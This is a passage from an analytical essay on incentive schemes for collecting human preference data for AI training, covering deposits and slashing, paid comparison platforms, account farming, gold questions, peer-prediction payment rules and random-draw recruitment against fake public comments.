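A deposit also has to stay locked until someone has time to find the bad work. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) deals with operators who cheat and then withdraw their money. In its scheme, the deposit remains at risk for a fixed period after the owner asks for it back, and the amount at risk falls steadily to zero over that period. With a $5 deposit and a ten-day period, a collector who discovered the cheating on the eighth day could take only $1. A collector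 of preference data might not notice anything wrong until after training a model, possibly months later.

### What happens to an honest dissenter?

The proof in *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* assumes that nobody successfully challenges honest work. This is hard to guarantee for value judgments if other people's opinions decide what counts as good. On its *Proof-of-Quality* page, Sapien promotes the system for "subjective judgments" and says that reviewers who align with the consensus earn rewards and "others are slashed".

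Suppose a careful contributor often holds minority views and has a 30% chance of losing the $5 deposit on each judgment. Their expected earnings are

0.70 × $0.50 − 0.30 × $5 − $0.40 = −$1.55

They would still lose about $0.43 per judgment if the penalty were reduced to 25% of the deposit. With the full penalty, a careful contributor would break even only if they lost the deposit on fewer than 1.8% of their judgments. By comparison, the labellers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* disagreed with each other 28% of the time.

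The collector could raise the reward until this contributor broke even, but someone who guesses what the majority will say would gain much more. Suppose that person asks a chatbot and matches the majority 90% of the time, which is plausible because AI models matched human raters in up to 90% of cases in the *TaP* sample.

| How the contributor answers | Chance of losing the deposit | Effort cost | Earnings with a $0.50 reward | Earnings with a $2.72 reward |
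|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives their own considered view | 30% | $0.40 | −$1.55 | $0.00 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | $0 | −$2.25 | −$1.14 |
| Asks a chatbot what most people prefer | 10% | $0 | −$0.05 | $1.95 |

The deposit punishes random clicking, but a worker who sides with the majority also ends up *r* + *s* better off than one who sides against it. At the lower reward, that is $5.50, eleven times the reward. The same sum deters careless work, so a collector who raises the deposit for that reason also increases the pressure to conform.

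Adding reviewers would protect someone who is right about a fact, but it makes a dissenter more likely to be outvoted. Suppose 30% of all reviewers share a contributor's taste. If the collector picks five reviewers at random, there is an 84% chance that most of them will disagree with the contributor. With 25 reviewers, the chance rises to 98%.

*TRUST* (2026), a proposed system for auditing AI services, treats any vote against the consensus as incorrect, as did its earlier version, *TRUST* (2025). Each such vote lowers the auditor's reputation, and a lower reputation makes a financial penalty for the next one more likely. Suppose the chance of a penalty ranges from 10% with a perfect reputation to 50% with the worst. An auditor who disagrees with the consensus 5% of the time would face an average chance of 12% per dissenting vote, and one who disagrees 30% of the time would face 22%. The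 second auditor would disagree six times as often but pay eleven times as many penalties. That may be reasonable for checking a logical step, but not for judging whether a reply is too blunt.

Shelby, a network that pays people to store data, doesn't allow penalties by vote. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) explains that a majority could otherwise punish a minority that had behaved correctly. The network confiscates a deposit only on evidence from audits recorded on the blockchain. A collector of value judgments could likewise confiscate deposits for running two accounts or selling one, but never for an opinion. This would protect dissenters but do little about careless reading, which seldom leaves proof.

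Sapien's newer design partly avoids the problem. The later version of Sapien's *Proof of Quality* describes reviewers scoring each item from 0 to 100 against a rubric, or list of standards, written by the customer. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a reply names its source, but they may still disagree about whether it is kind, and could lose money for understanding the word differently. The customer also decides what counts as good, so a collector who wants to learn the reviewers' own values would need to ask them something else.

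Stone writes that the most valuable information often lies in disagreement. But reviewers have a reason to hide disagreement if they expect it to cost them money.

### Who can afford a deposit?

A $5 deposit is about 20 minutes' pay for the median worker in the US data-worker survey described earlier, but about seven hours' pay at the median Indonesian wage that Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated. A collector who needs opinions from both countries would therefore find it harder to recruit in Indonesia, even if everyone there was honest and would eventually get the deposit back.

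Under Sapien's original rules, people who could lock up more money earned more for the same work. Depositing 2,500 tokens for a year multiplied the normal reward by 1.5, while depositing 250 tokens for 30 days multiplied it by 1.004. Larger and longer deposits also gave people access to higher tiers of tasks.

Stone argues that people who are confident in their judgment will stake more, so the size of a deposit is some evidence of the judgment's quality. But the size also depends on how much money a person has. Stone acknowledges that a system can become "pay-to-win" if rich participants can outweigh everyone else, and says that Sapien is still comparing ways to prevent this.

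Suppose each of the 100 raters in the earlier 55-to-45 vote deposits $5, and votes count in proportion to deposits. Answer A has $275 behind it and answer B has $225. Someone with a single account can change the result by depositing $51 on B. Deposits deter an attacker only if the attack might fail. Here B becomes the consensus, so the attacker gets the deposit back with a reward, and the 55 people who honestly chose A could lose theirs.

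One remedy Stone mentions is to give each extra dollar less influence than the last. If a vote counted as the square root of its deposit, the attacker would need more than $500 in one account. But the attacker could also succeed by splitting just $55 equally among 11 accounts. *An Incentive-Compatible Reward Sharing Mechanism for Mitigating Mirroring Attacks* (2025) analyses such splitting among services that supply data to blockchains. In its model, an owner of several accounts does best by putting the minimum deposit on all but one of them. Reducing the influence of wealth therefore works only if the collector can also tell which accounts share an owner.

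Stone's other options have drawbacks too. A cap on each reviewer's share of the total would also limit a single account but not a person using several. Picking the reviewers with the largest deposits would let the people with the most to spend decide. Drawing reviewers at random, favoring those with high reputations, would make an attack less certain to succeed, but it would rely on reputation scores that Stone thinks people can sacrifice with little loss.

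### Sapien's retreat from deposits

In March 2026 Sapien closed the app where people did its paid tasks. Contributors still owed USDC, a stablecoin, had from March 5 to March 11 to report it, and the company warned that it might not review later claims. A blockchain makes it easy to show that a payment happened, but these contributors still depended on the company to pay them.

In May Sapien announced that it no longer required deposits on every project and that its original idea of staking on everything would have to evolve. It said customers need different levels of assurance, so it would apply deposits where they add value. It was now concentrating on highly skilled reviewers in fields such as security, robotics and medical imaging, where mistakes are expensive. It said the basic weekly tasks that many people had done for money would not return in their previous form.

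Sapien did not say that deposits had failed to improve quality. It may be hard to persuade a radiologist to buy tokens before starting work, though the company didn't give that as a reason. Sapien still offers deposits as an option.

The rules on withdrawing money have become looser as well. Sapien originally charged everyone a 20% penalty for withdrawing early, including honest people who needed their money. CommunityOne's collection shows that Sapien later dropped the penalty and opened a new scheme that lets people withdraw after 24 hours. Money in the new scheme is at risk only if its owner chooses to lock it to back a reviewer.

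More recently, Sapien has described a system in which ten experts judge a small number of items, Sapien tests AI judges against their answers, and the AI judges then review 100 million items. Deposits can't make this system representative, because almost all the human judgment comes from ten people.

### Yupp's cash for comparisons

Yupp paid people to judge AI answers and required no deposit. It launched on June 13, 2025, with $33 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users typed a question, saw answers from two or more models side by side, and picked the best. They could also give reasons, such as style or speed. Each choice produced a digitally signed record that developers could use to train or test models.

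Users of the chatbot covered in Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* spent credits to ask questions and earned them by giving feedback. The reporter, Amanda Caswell, describes getting a digital scratch card, usually worth up to 250 credits, after each round of feedback. A thousand credits were worth $1, and users could cash out at most $10 a day and $50 a month. Caswell made $6 in about half an hour.

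Yupp said that better feedback would earn more credits. But Caswell noticed that ticking more feedback options seemed to earn more, though the amounts were so random that it was hard to be sure. If she was right, Yupp was partly paying for the quantity of feedback.

With no deposit, the deterrence condition becomes *c* > *p* × *r*. A typical card was worth at most $0.25, so even if Yupp had caught every careless judgment, it could not have made careful reading worthwhile for someone who valued the extra time at more than $0.25. This matters less for people who asked questions they cared about, because they would have read the answers anyway. Bankless thought this was Yupp's main advantage over sites that give people artificial tasks.

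People who came mainly for the money had no such reason to read. *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025) appeared one day after the launch. Some of its advice, such as giving consistent feedback and exploring different kinds of models, would have produced good data. The guide also recommends making 10 to 20 comparisons a day, always choosing a winner, and leaving comments such as "Model A demonstrated greater factual accuracy". It suggests inviting "real friends or well-maintained secondary accounts" and not forcing the volume of withdrawals, because that "looks artificial". One guide can't show how many people followed such advice, but someone had already worked out how to look like a valuable contributor.

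Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and several AI laboratories as paying customers. On March 31, 2026, less than ten months after its launch, it announced its closure. Telecom Live's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reports that the founder, Pankaj Gupta, blamed a lack of strong product-market fit, meaning that too few customers wanted the product. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, Gupta said the future belonged to "agentic systems", which connect models to tools and memory, rather than to models alone. The company returned its remaining money to investors.

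Failory's *Paid to use AI*, a newsletter about failed start-ups, argues that Yupp also closed because AI laboratories had moved their spending from ordinary users' preferences to expert judgments, and because users got tired of comparing answers. Both explanations are plausible, but they are the newsletter's inferences and aren't based on measurements of Yupp's data. The closure therefore isn't evidence that cash had attracted bad judgments. The fact that Yupp had paying customers doesn't show that the judgments were good either, since a laboratory can buy data to try it out.

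### Farming rewards with many accounts

Cryptocurrency projects often give free tokens to early users to build a loyal following. These giveaways, called airdrops, encourage farming, in which one person uses many accounts to collect the rewards of many users. The hope of an airdrop may explain why the Yupp guide advises withdrawing $1 to $5 every week and alternating between two blockchains. Doing so earns no extra cash, but it would make an account look active if Yupp ever rewarded its early users with tokens. The guide doesn't mention a giveaway, so this motive is a guess.

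Idena paid every verified account, and farming became so extensive that 23 operators ended up with at least 40% of the accounts. A Yupp account could have been worth as much to a farmer, since it could cash out up to $50, while Idena's rewards came to roughly $20 to $60 a month per account. Users could join Yupp with just a Google account.

Yupp's farmers would have had to do more work than Idena's, though. At Caswell's rate, reaching the monthly limit took a little over four hours, but a program that picked answers automatically would have removed most of that work. A monthly limit also caps what each account can cost the company, but it gives heavy users a reason to open a second account. Neither these points nor Idena's figures show how much farming took place on Yupp.

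### Points that people can't sell

Part of the trouble is using one token both as a sign of merit and as money. In *A Novel Framework for Reputation-Based Systems*, Esber and Kominers imagine a charity that gives a token to anyone who completes 500 hours of community service. If people can sell the token, nobody can tell whether its owner earned it or bought it. The token then loses its value as a sign of good character, and buyers eventually lose interest.

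Esber and Kominers propose separating reputation from payment. Contributors earn points that they can't transfer, and people with points regularly receive coins that they can sell. Points would gradually expire, so that someone who did good work years ago couldn't keep earning coins from it indefinitely. Both have financial ties to cryptocurrency projects, Esber as an investor and Kominers as an adviser, but the distinction would be useful even if the collector paid in ordinary money. For preference data, points could decide who reviews other people's work and coins could pay for it, so that a rich newcomer couldn't buy a reviewer's position.

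The formula that turns points into coins also affects how many accounts people open. Suppose each account receives coins equal to the square root of its points, which favours newcomers. Someone with 100 points in one account gets 10 coins, but with the same points split evenly across four accounts they would get 5 coins in each, or 20 in total. Esber and Kominers warn that anonymous users can exploit such a formula. Paying the same for every point removes the advantage of splitting. Paying more per point to accounts with more points makes splitting a disadvantage, but it would favour early arrivals.

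Making points non-transferable doesn't stop people from selling the whole account, as already happens with Outlier accounts. It also doesn't settle how contributors earn the points. If they earn them by agreeing with the majority, dissenters will lose influence instead of deposits.

### Do deposits improve the judgments themselves?

In an announcement reproduced by CommunityOne, Sapien reports that in a trial on car industry data, Proof of Quality found all nine errors among 250 labels and cut human review by 74% by using AI to sort the labels first. This is promising for finding mistakes, but nine errors are very few. A system that caught only 72% of errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all nine. Sapien also ran the trial itself. Labels on car data normally have right answers, so the trial provides little evidence about matters of taste.

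Neither this trial nor Yupp's sales figures are an independent test of whether tokens or deposits get people to report their preferences honestly. Such a test would need to separate careful answers from conforming ones, because deposits could increase both. A researcher could ask people to compare answers privately for a flat fee, then randomly assign half of them to judge similar pairs with a deposit at stake. Suppose the split between blunt and gentle answers was 55 to 45 before the deposit. If the split stayed the same with the deposit and people repeated their choices more consistently, the deposit probably made them more careful. If it moved to 75 to 25, many of them were probably guessing what the others would say.

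## Can a payment rule reward honesty when no answer is known to be right?

Deposit and reputation systems usually compare a contributor's answers with other people's, so they reward anyone who can guess what others will say. When a question has a known correct answer, a collector can avoid this by paying for that answer. For other questions, economists and computer scientists have designed payment formulas that still use other people's answers but, under certain assumptions, pay the most for honest answers.

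### A bonus for passing gold questions

Under a gold-question bonus, the collector pays a fixed sum for a batch of comparisons and adds a bonus if the rater gets enough of the hidden gold questions right. The rater doesn't know which questions decide the bonus, so the safest course is to read everything.

Suppose a batch contains ten gold questions, and a rater who gets at least eight right earns a $5 bonus. Careful reading costs the rater $3 in time and effort. A careful rater who gets each gold question right 95% of the time will pass 98.8% of the time, while someone clicking at random will pass 5.5%. The careful rater can expect $4.67 more in bonuses, which exceeds the $3 cost of reading carefully.

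Adding gold questions makes the test more accurate, but it also lets raters ease off. With a pass mark of 80%, someone who gets 90% of answers right passes a 20-question test 96% of the time and a 100-question test 99.9% of the time. A rater capable of 95% can therefore slip to 90% on the longer test with almost no risk of failing. To prevent this, the collector has to set the pass mark close to the standard it wants, but then some raters who meet that standard will miss the bonus by bad luck. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, prove that with *n* gold questions this risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), whereas it would shrink exponentially if raters' effort were fixed. They suggest a few tens to a hundred gold questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

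Paying for each gold question answered correctly may work better than an all-or-nothing bonus. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a company loses because it can't observe raters' effort. With n gold questions, the loss shrinks as 1/n under per-answer pay and as 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. If these rates held exactly, a company with 25 gold questions could halve its loss by using 50 with per-answer pay, but would need about 75 with a bonus. Both results assume that raters dislike risk.

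### Gold questions on matters of opinion

Liu and colleagues say that a good gold question must have an answer that is certain and must look like the other questions. To find such questions, they use the comparisons where an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model agreed with the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

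They then asked 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer of two replies in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Half the raters saw ordinary-looking gold questions, and the other half saw the same two with an added line telling them which reply to pick. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting both gold questions right. With the ordinary-looking questions, raters who passed got 92.2% of the other comparisons right, and those who failed got 81.1%. With the added instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

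The ordinary-looking questions separated raters better, but the 11-point gap is less than one comparison out of seven. Since everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. A chatbot would probably also pass a test made of questions that are easy for a reward model.

The two requirements conflict when a project is mostly about contested values, because a question with an obvious answer will stand out. If the collector uses contested questions as gold questions instead, honest people will fail. Suppose only 60% of careful raters would give the answer the collector marked as right. In the $5 contract, a careful rater would then pass 16.7% of the time. The expected gain from careful reading would fall from $4.67 to 56 cents, well below its $3 cost.

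Nor does it help much to have an expert judge the same comparisons. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the chance that a rater agrees with the expert is

(1 + c × η) / 2

where η is the share of comparisons the rater reads carefully and *c* measures how clear-cut the questions are. If the rater and the expert would each choose the same answer with 95% probability, *c* is 0.81 and a careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time. If the probability is 60%, *c* is only 0.04 and a careful rater agrees 52% of the time, barely more than someone clicking at random. On three of the four datasets the paper examines, a company would have to check between 100 and 500 of each rater's answers to identify careless raters with reasonable confidence. A company that could afford so many expert checks could simply hire the experts as raters.

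The paper recommends repeating questions instead. Its main calculation of the financial benefit assumes that careful people repeat their answer 99% of the time, but the figure in the small experiment described earlier was 68%. The paper reports a similar pattern under other assumptions about consistency.

### Why paying for agreement rewards guessing

Peer prediction uses another rater's answer in place of the missing gold answer. The simplest version pays two raters whenever they agree.

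Suppose two raters judge whether chatbot replies are harmful, and each calls 10% of them harmful. They agree that 4% of replies are harmful and 84% are harmless, and they disagree about the other 12%. If each rater gets $1 whenever they agree, an honest rater earns 88 cents per reply on average, while a rater who calls everything harmless without reading earns 90 cents. When an honest rater finds a reply harmful, the other rater agrees only 40% of the time, so saying "harmful" earns 40 cents on average and saying "harmless" earns 60.

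In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the term "peer prediction" and showed how to adjust the payments so that honesty pays best. But their method requires the person collecting the answers to know in advance how the raters' answers are related.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets this information from the raters themselves. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is

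log (actual share giving this answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. The formula therefore pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people expected, even if most people disagree with them. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose raters predict that 20% of people will prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one, and 30% actually do. Each person who chose the gentle reply scores log(30/20), or 0.41, while each person in the majority scores log(70/80), or −0.13.

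The method rewards honesty because people can infer something about other people's tastes from their own. Whichever reply someone likes, gentle or blunt, they have a reason to think it is more popular than other raters expect. They should therefore expect their honest answer to score best. The argument assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and draw the same kind of conclusion from their own taste. The method also requires a prediction with every judgment, which is a lot of extra work for someone making hundreds of comparisons.

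In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a rule that doesn't need the predictions. A rater earns $1 for agreeing with a peer on the same question, but loses $1 if their answer to one question matches the peer's answer to another. Someone who calls every reply harmless matches the peer 90% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing on average. An honest rater matches the peer 88% of the time on the same question and 82% of the time on different ones, so they earn an average of 6 cents.

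This rule also rewards honesty from a rater who finds a reply harmful, even though the peer will probably disagree. Calling the reply harmful earns an average of 40 − 10 = 30 cents, while calling it harmless loses an average of 90 − 60 = 30 cents.

### Paying for comparisons between AI answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule assumes that the questions are interchangeable before anyone answers them. Comparisons are not interchangeable, because people who prefer X to Y and Y to Z will usually prefer X to Z. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this relationship between comparisons.

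Suppose Dana has compared answers X and Y. The collector picks a third answer, Z, and finds two other raters: Eli, who compared Z with Y, and Farah, who compared Z with X. Dana's choice counts as +1 if she chose X and −1 if she chose Y. Eli's and Farah's choices count as +1 if they chose Z and −1 if they didn't. Dana's payment in dollars is

(Dana × Eli) − (Dana × Farah)

Dana's own preference is evidence about the other two choices. If she likes X better than Y, X is probably good and Y is probably poor, so Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X.

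| Eli's choice | Farah's choice | Dana's pay if she reports X | Dana's pay if she reports Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z over Y | X over Z | $2 | −$2 |
| Z over Y | Z over X | $0 | $0 |
| Y over Z | X over Z | $0 | $0 |
| Y over Z | Z over X | −$2 | $2 |

Dana loses money only when the three choices form a cycle, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

Suppose all six quality rankings of the three answers are equally likely, and raters choose the better of two neighbours in the ranking 80% of the time and the best over the worst 90% of the time. If Dana prefers X to Y, averaging over the six rankings gives a 60% chance that Eli chose Z over Y and a 40% chance that Farah chose Z over X. Dana can expect to gain 40 cents by reporting X and lose 40 cents by reporting Y. Clicking at random earns nothing on average.

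Few people would accept work that can cost them money, so the collector might add $2 to every payment. Dana would then earn $2.40 on average for an honest judgment and $2 for a random click. The collector could scale both amounts down, but still only a sixth of its spending would reward reading.

Chen and colleagues prove that truth-telling is an equilibrium, which means that if everyone else is honest, each rater can expect to earn the most by being honest too. This doesn't guarantee honesty, because if everyone else clicks at random, Dana earns nothing on average whatever she reports, so she has no financial reason to read. They also prove that raters earn more when everyone is honest than when everyone clicks at random. No other equilibrium in which all raters behave the same way pays them more, though one pays the same, in which everyone reports the opposite of what they prefer.

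The proof doesn't rule out a more profitable arrangement in which raters play different roles. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely because it would take complex coordination.

The rule also assumes that raters have roughly the same ranking in mind and differ only by chance. Suppose instead Dana knows that 30% of the other raters share her taste and 70% have the opposite taste. On average, she would lose 16 cents by being honest and gain 16 cents by lying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail for political opinions and other polarised subjects. A collector could limit Dana's matches to people who share her outlook, but would first have to find out what that outlook is.

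### Tests on sushi rankings and music fans

Chen and colleagues tested their rule on an existing dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what each person would have earned on average over 100 random draws, each with three kinds of sushi and two other people. With the real rankings, 78.5% of people would have earned a positive amount, and the average payment was 0.138 on a scale from −2 to 2. In their main test, on 249 women with similar backgrounds, more than 75% would have earned a positive amount with the real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random.

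The sushi test shows that the formula can separate real preferences from random ones even in data that don't fit its assumptions perfectly. Among the 249 women, only 69% of the sets of three kinds of sushi met the strict consistency condition the proof requires. But more than a fifth of the 5,000 people would have earned nothing or lost money, presumably because their tastes were unusual. They ranked the sushi without expecting these payments, so they had no financial reason to lie. For the same reason, the test can't show how people would behave if they knew the rule.

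The second dataset covers 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and doesn't involve comparisons. Chen and colleagues adapted the rule to reward people for agreeing with a friend about whether they listen to an artist, and penalise them for agreeing with someone who isn't a friend. For Lady Gaga, 76% of users would have earned a positive amount, with an average of 0.37, compared with an average of 0.137 for the Beatles. People who collect preference data seldom know who their raters' friends are, and asking would create the same sensitive map of relationships that vouching systems do.

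### Raters who care about more than the average

All of these rules pay a rater the most on average for answering honestly, which is enough to make honesty the rater's best choice only if each extra dollar is worth the same to them. A rater who must reach a cutoff to earn a bonus may prefer a gamble that pays less on average.

Peer truth serum, a rule that pays more for agreeing on rare answers, shows how this can happen. In the example with harmful replies, it would pay $10 when both raters say "harmful" and $1.11 when both say "harmless". An honest rater would earn an average of $1.33 per reply, and someone who called everything harmful would earn $1. But the honest rater would get the $10 payment on only 4% of replies, while the rater who called everything harmful would get it on 10%. If a bonus depended on getting that payment at least once in a short batch, calling everything harmful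 would be the better strategy.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter standard. An honest rater must be at least as likely to reach any given score as a rater using any other strategy, provided the other raters are honest. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however they feel about risk. They find that none of the established rules they examined meets this standard without strong assumptions.

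A simple fix is to hold a lottery for a fixed prize, with the rater's score as the chance of winning. A rater who scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a 70% chance. Because there is only one prize, raters can do better only by raising their chance of winning, which honesty already maximises. The disadvantage is that pay depends much more on luck. For plain agreement over 100 questions, the lottery makes pay ten times less responsive to effort, relative to its random variation. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a small lottery for each recovers some of that responsiveness.

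Zhang and colleagues' own rule, enforced agreement, limits how much a rater can gain by overusing the popular answer. The collector fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear. If the target is 50 "harmful" and 50 "harmless" and a rater says "harmless" 70 times, the collector picks 20 of those answers at random and changes them to "harmful" before counting agreements. The collector could still train the model on the original answers. The proof covers only questions with two possible answers, and it requires that a rater be more likely to give either answer when the other rater gives it too.

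Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 raters and 500 tasks to compare how much different payment rules would cost to get the same level of effort. Enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores cost the least. The simulated raters always chose the level of effort that paid them best, which real people may not do.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends the stricter standard to whole rankings. Raters put several answers in order, and the collector pays them according to how many pairs they place in the same order as one randomly chosen peer. Four answers make six pairs, so a rater who agrees with the peer on five and disagrees on one scores (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Yu proves that honesty meets the stricter standard for a broad class of ranking models. In tests on simulated data and the sushi rankings, this rule was more responsive to effort, relative to its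 random variation, than the other rules tested.

### When raters ask the same chatbot

Peer prediction assumes that raters who agree more often than chance have probably read the answers and reacted to them. But raters who ask the same chatbot also agree more often than chance. Suppose careful raters agree on 72% of comparisons, raters who copy a chatbot agree on 90%, and raters' choices on different comparisons match half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would then pay 22 cents per comparison for careful reading and 40 cents for copying. It would pay even more for a shared shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer, because two raters using it would always agree.

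In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the collector ask an AI model the same questions as the raters. They then use a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but compare raters' answers only across questions to which the AI gave the same answer. Among questions where the AI chose the first reply, for example, two raters who copied it would always match, so the penalty for matching on different questions would cancel the reward for matching on the same one.

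Careful raters can still earn something on these comparisons. Suppose two of them both choose the first reply on 55% of comparisons, both choose the second on 15%, and disagree on the remaining 30%. Their answers match 70% of the time when they judge the same comparison and 58% of the time when they judge different ones, so the rule pays them 12 cents.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 real comparisons of AI answers. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. The collector's AI was also GPT-4. When one original rater and one cheat were picked at random, their method scored the original rater higher 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of the four other methods. In the least favourable tenth of mixes of cheats, the other methods fell to 45% or below, which is worse than chance, while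 Zhang and colleagues' method fell to 77% or below. For labelling hateful, offensive or toxic comments, its advantage over the best alternative was only one or two percentage points.

An 85% success rate is useful for deciding whose work to review, but too low for automatically withholding pay. The method works best when the collector uses the same model as the cheats, because a different model doesn't account for all the answers the cheats share. If the collector doesn't know which model people are using, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score with each likely model and keeping the lowest. Labelling half of the questions with AI was usually enough to beat the version without AI labels.

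The method is much less reliable against someone who reads the answers and then mixes their own opinion with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues say that catching such people may require a lot of checking against known answers. They tested only five models, all now old. As models get better at predicting what people like, honest raters will agree with them more often, leaving less independent agreement to reward. Someone who sincerely shared the AI's preference on every question would score zero, just like someone who copied it.

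### One person per account, and no stake in the model

Peer prediction also assumes that the peers are separate people. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a careful rater in the earlier example earns 22 cents per comparison. If that person submits the same judgment from ten accounts, each account earns at least 22 cents on average, so the person earns at least $2.20 for one reading. Whenever the collector matches two of those accounts with each other, they agree and the rate rises to 50 cents. A collector who uses these formulas still needs identity checks.

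The rules also treat pay as the rater's only goal. Chen and colleagues leave out people who want to distort the ranking. In Dana's case, a lie costs 80 cents on average, the difference between gaining 40 cents and losing 40. Someone who wants to steer the model may accept that loss, just as people in the bargaining experiment described earlier gave up money to teach an AI about fairness. The collector can make lying more expensive by multiplying every payment, but that also means paying honest raters more.

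Paying raters more also does not address the problem Ghafouri and colleagues raised, that some people have no opinion to report. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a rater who has no preference between X and Y still has to choose one to get paid.

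## Does choosing participants by invitation or lot avoid the problem?

Payment rules, deposits and identity checks all deal with people who come to the collector. A collector can instead pick names from a list and ask only those people. Someone with a hundred fake accounts then gains nothing by volunteering them. The collector has to protect the list instead of the sign-up page, so the defence depends on how hard it is to add extra names to the list.

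### What 5% of the seats costs

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, describes an online meeting in March 2024 about how large platforms should use AI against false information. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, and 447 people took part.

If the ministry had accepted anyone who signed up and the same 447 people had come, an attacker would have needed only 24 fake accounts to hold 5% of the resulting 471 seats.

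With the draw, the attacker has to own phone numbers before the ministry picks any. Suppose Taiwan has 20 million numbers, so each has a 1% chance of getting a text. To expect about 5% of the seats, the attacker needs 5% of all replies, or 93. Getting 93 texts takes about 9,300 numbers. At the $2 per number assumed earlier, these cost $18,600, compared with $48 for 24 numbers in the open call.

The draw would be much safer if more honest people replied. Fewer than 1% did, while an attacker would reply to every text, so each of the attacker's phone numbers counts for as much as about 114 honest ones. If everyone who got a text had replied, the attacker would have needed more than a million numbers. An attacker could also gain by lying about age or region, because the ministry balanced the group on those traits and some places were hard to fill.

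After the draw, an attacker would need to bribe only 23 of the 447 people. But the attacker would have to find out who they were, and any of them could report the offer.

### When anyone can comment

Open calls can be easy to flood with fake responses. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

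The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fakes. NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021) puts the campaign's cost at $4.2 million, or about 49 cents a comment. At that price, the 24 places in the open assembly would cost $12. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that one college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million.

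The broadband industry hired marketing firms that used prizes to gather comments on net neutrality, according to CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021). Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that some 8.5 million fake comments used the names and details of real people without their consent. Checking that each commenter existed would not have exposed these fakes. Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, but New York's attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

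In 2023 the UK health department asked the public about restricting disposable vapes, among other measures. It classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) as fake, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). With the fakes included, 81.3% of responses opposed the restrictions, but 79.6% of the remaining responses supported them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). The department ignored the fakes and the ban went ahead.

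These fakes were crude. Nearly all of them answered the same three multiple-choice questions, and the department said that such responses often came in rapid bursts from a few network addresses. But the department withheld its detection methods and the technical data, so the researchers could not check its classification, and outsiders have to trust that it didn't discard real opponents of the ban. A random draw avoids this problem because nobody has to recognise a fake.

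### Taiwan's text-message lottery

The 2024 assembly was hard to infiltrate, but Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, overstates this in saying that "the Beijing trolls cannot enter this protected conversation". A government could afford 9,300 phone numbers, though it would also need people or convincing programs to use them. Participants spoke in 44 online groups of about ten, all on the same afternoon, so one person could not easily have filled several seats.

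The assembly's organisers also recruited about 50 digital professionals separately, by sending a survey link to technology and media companies or sharing it through online social networks. These professionals made up about 11% of the participants, more than twice the share in the earlier calculation. Recruitment through the link would have been an easier way to plant people in the assembly than buying phone numbers. But the organisers put the professionals in separate groups, which kept them out of the other participants' discussions.

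Tang describes the participants as a mirror of Taiwan's population in gender, education, residence and occupation. The ministry's figures don't support this for education and occupation. The ministry balanced the sample on gender, age and residence. It also wanted about 54% of participants to be people who needed a computer or the internet at work, but 93% were. Of all participants, 88% had a college or postgraduate degree. Nobody came from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu.

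The discussions changed participants' opinions. Before them, about 83% wanted to make platforms disclose the AI algorithms they use to analyse content, compared with 56% afterwards. Ghafouri and colleagues' worry that people answer without holding an opinion applies less to someone who has spent an afternoon hearing arguments. But such a large shift shows how much influence the people who write the briefing materials and choose the experts could have.

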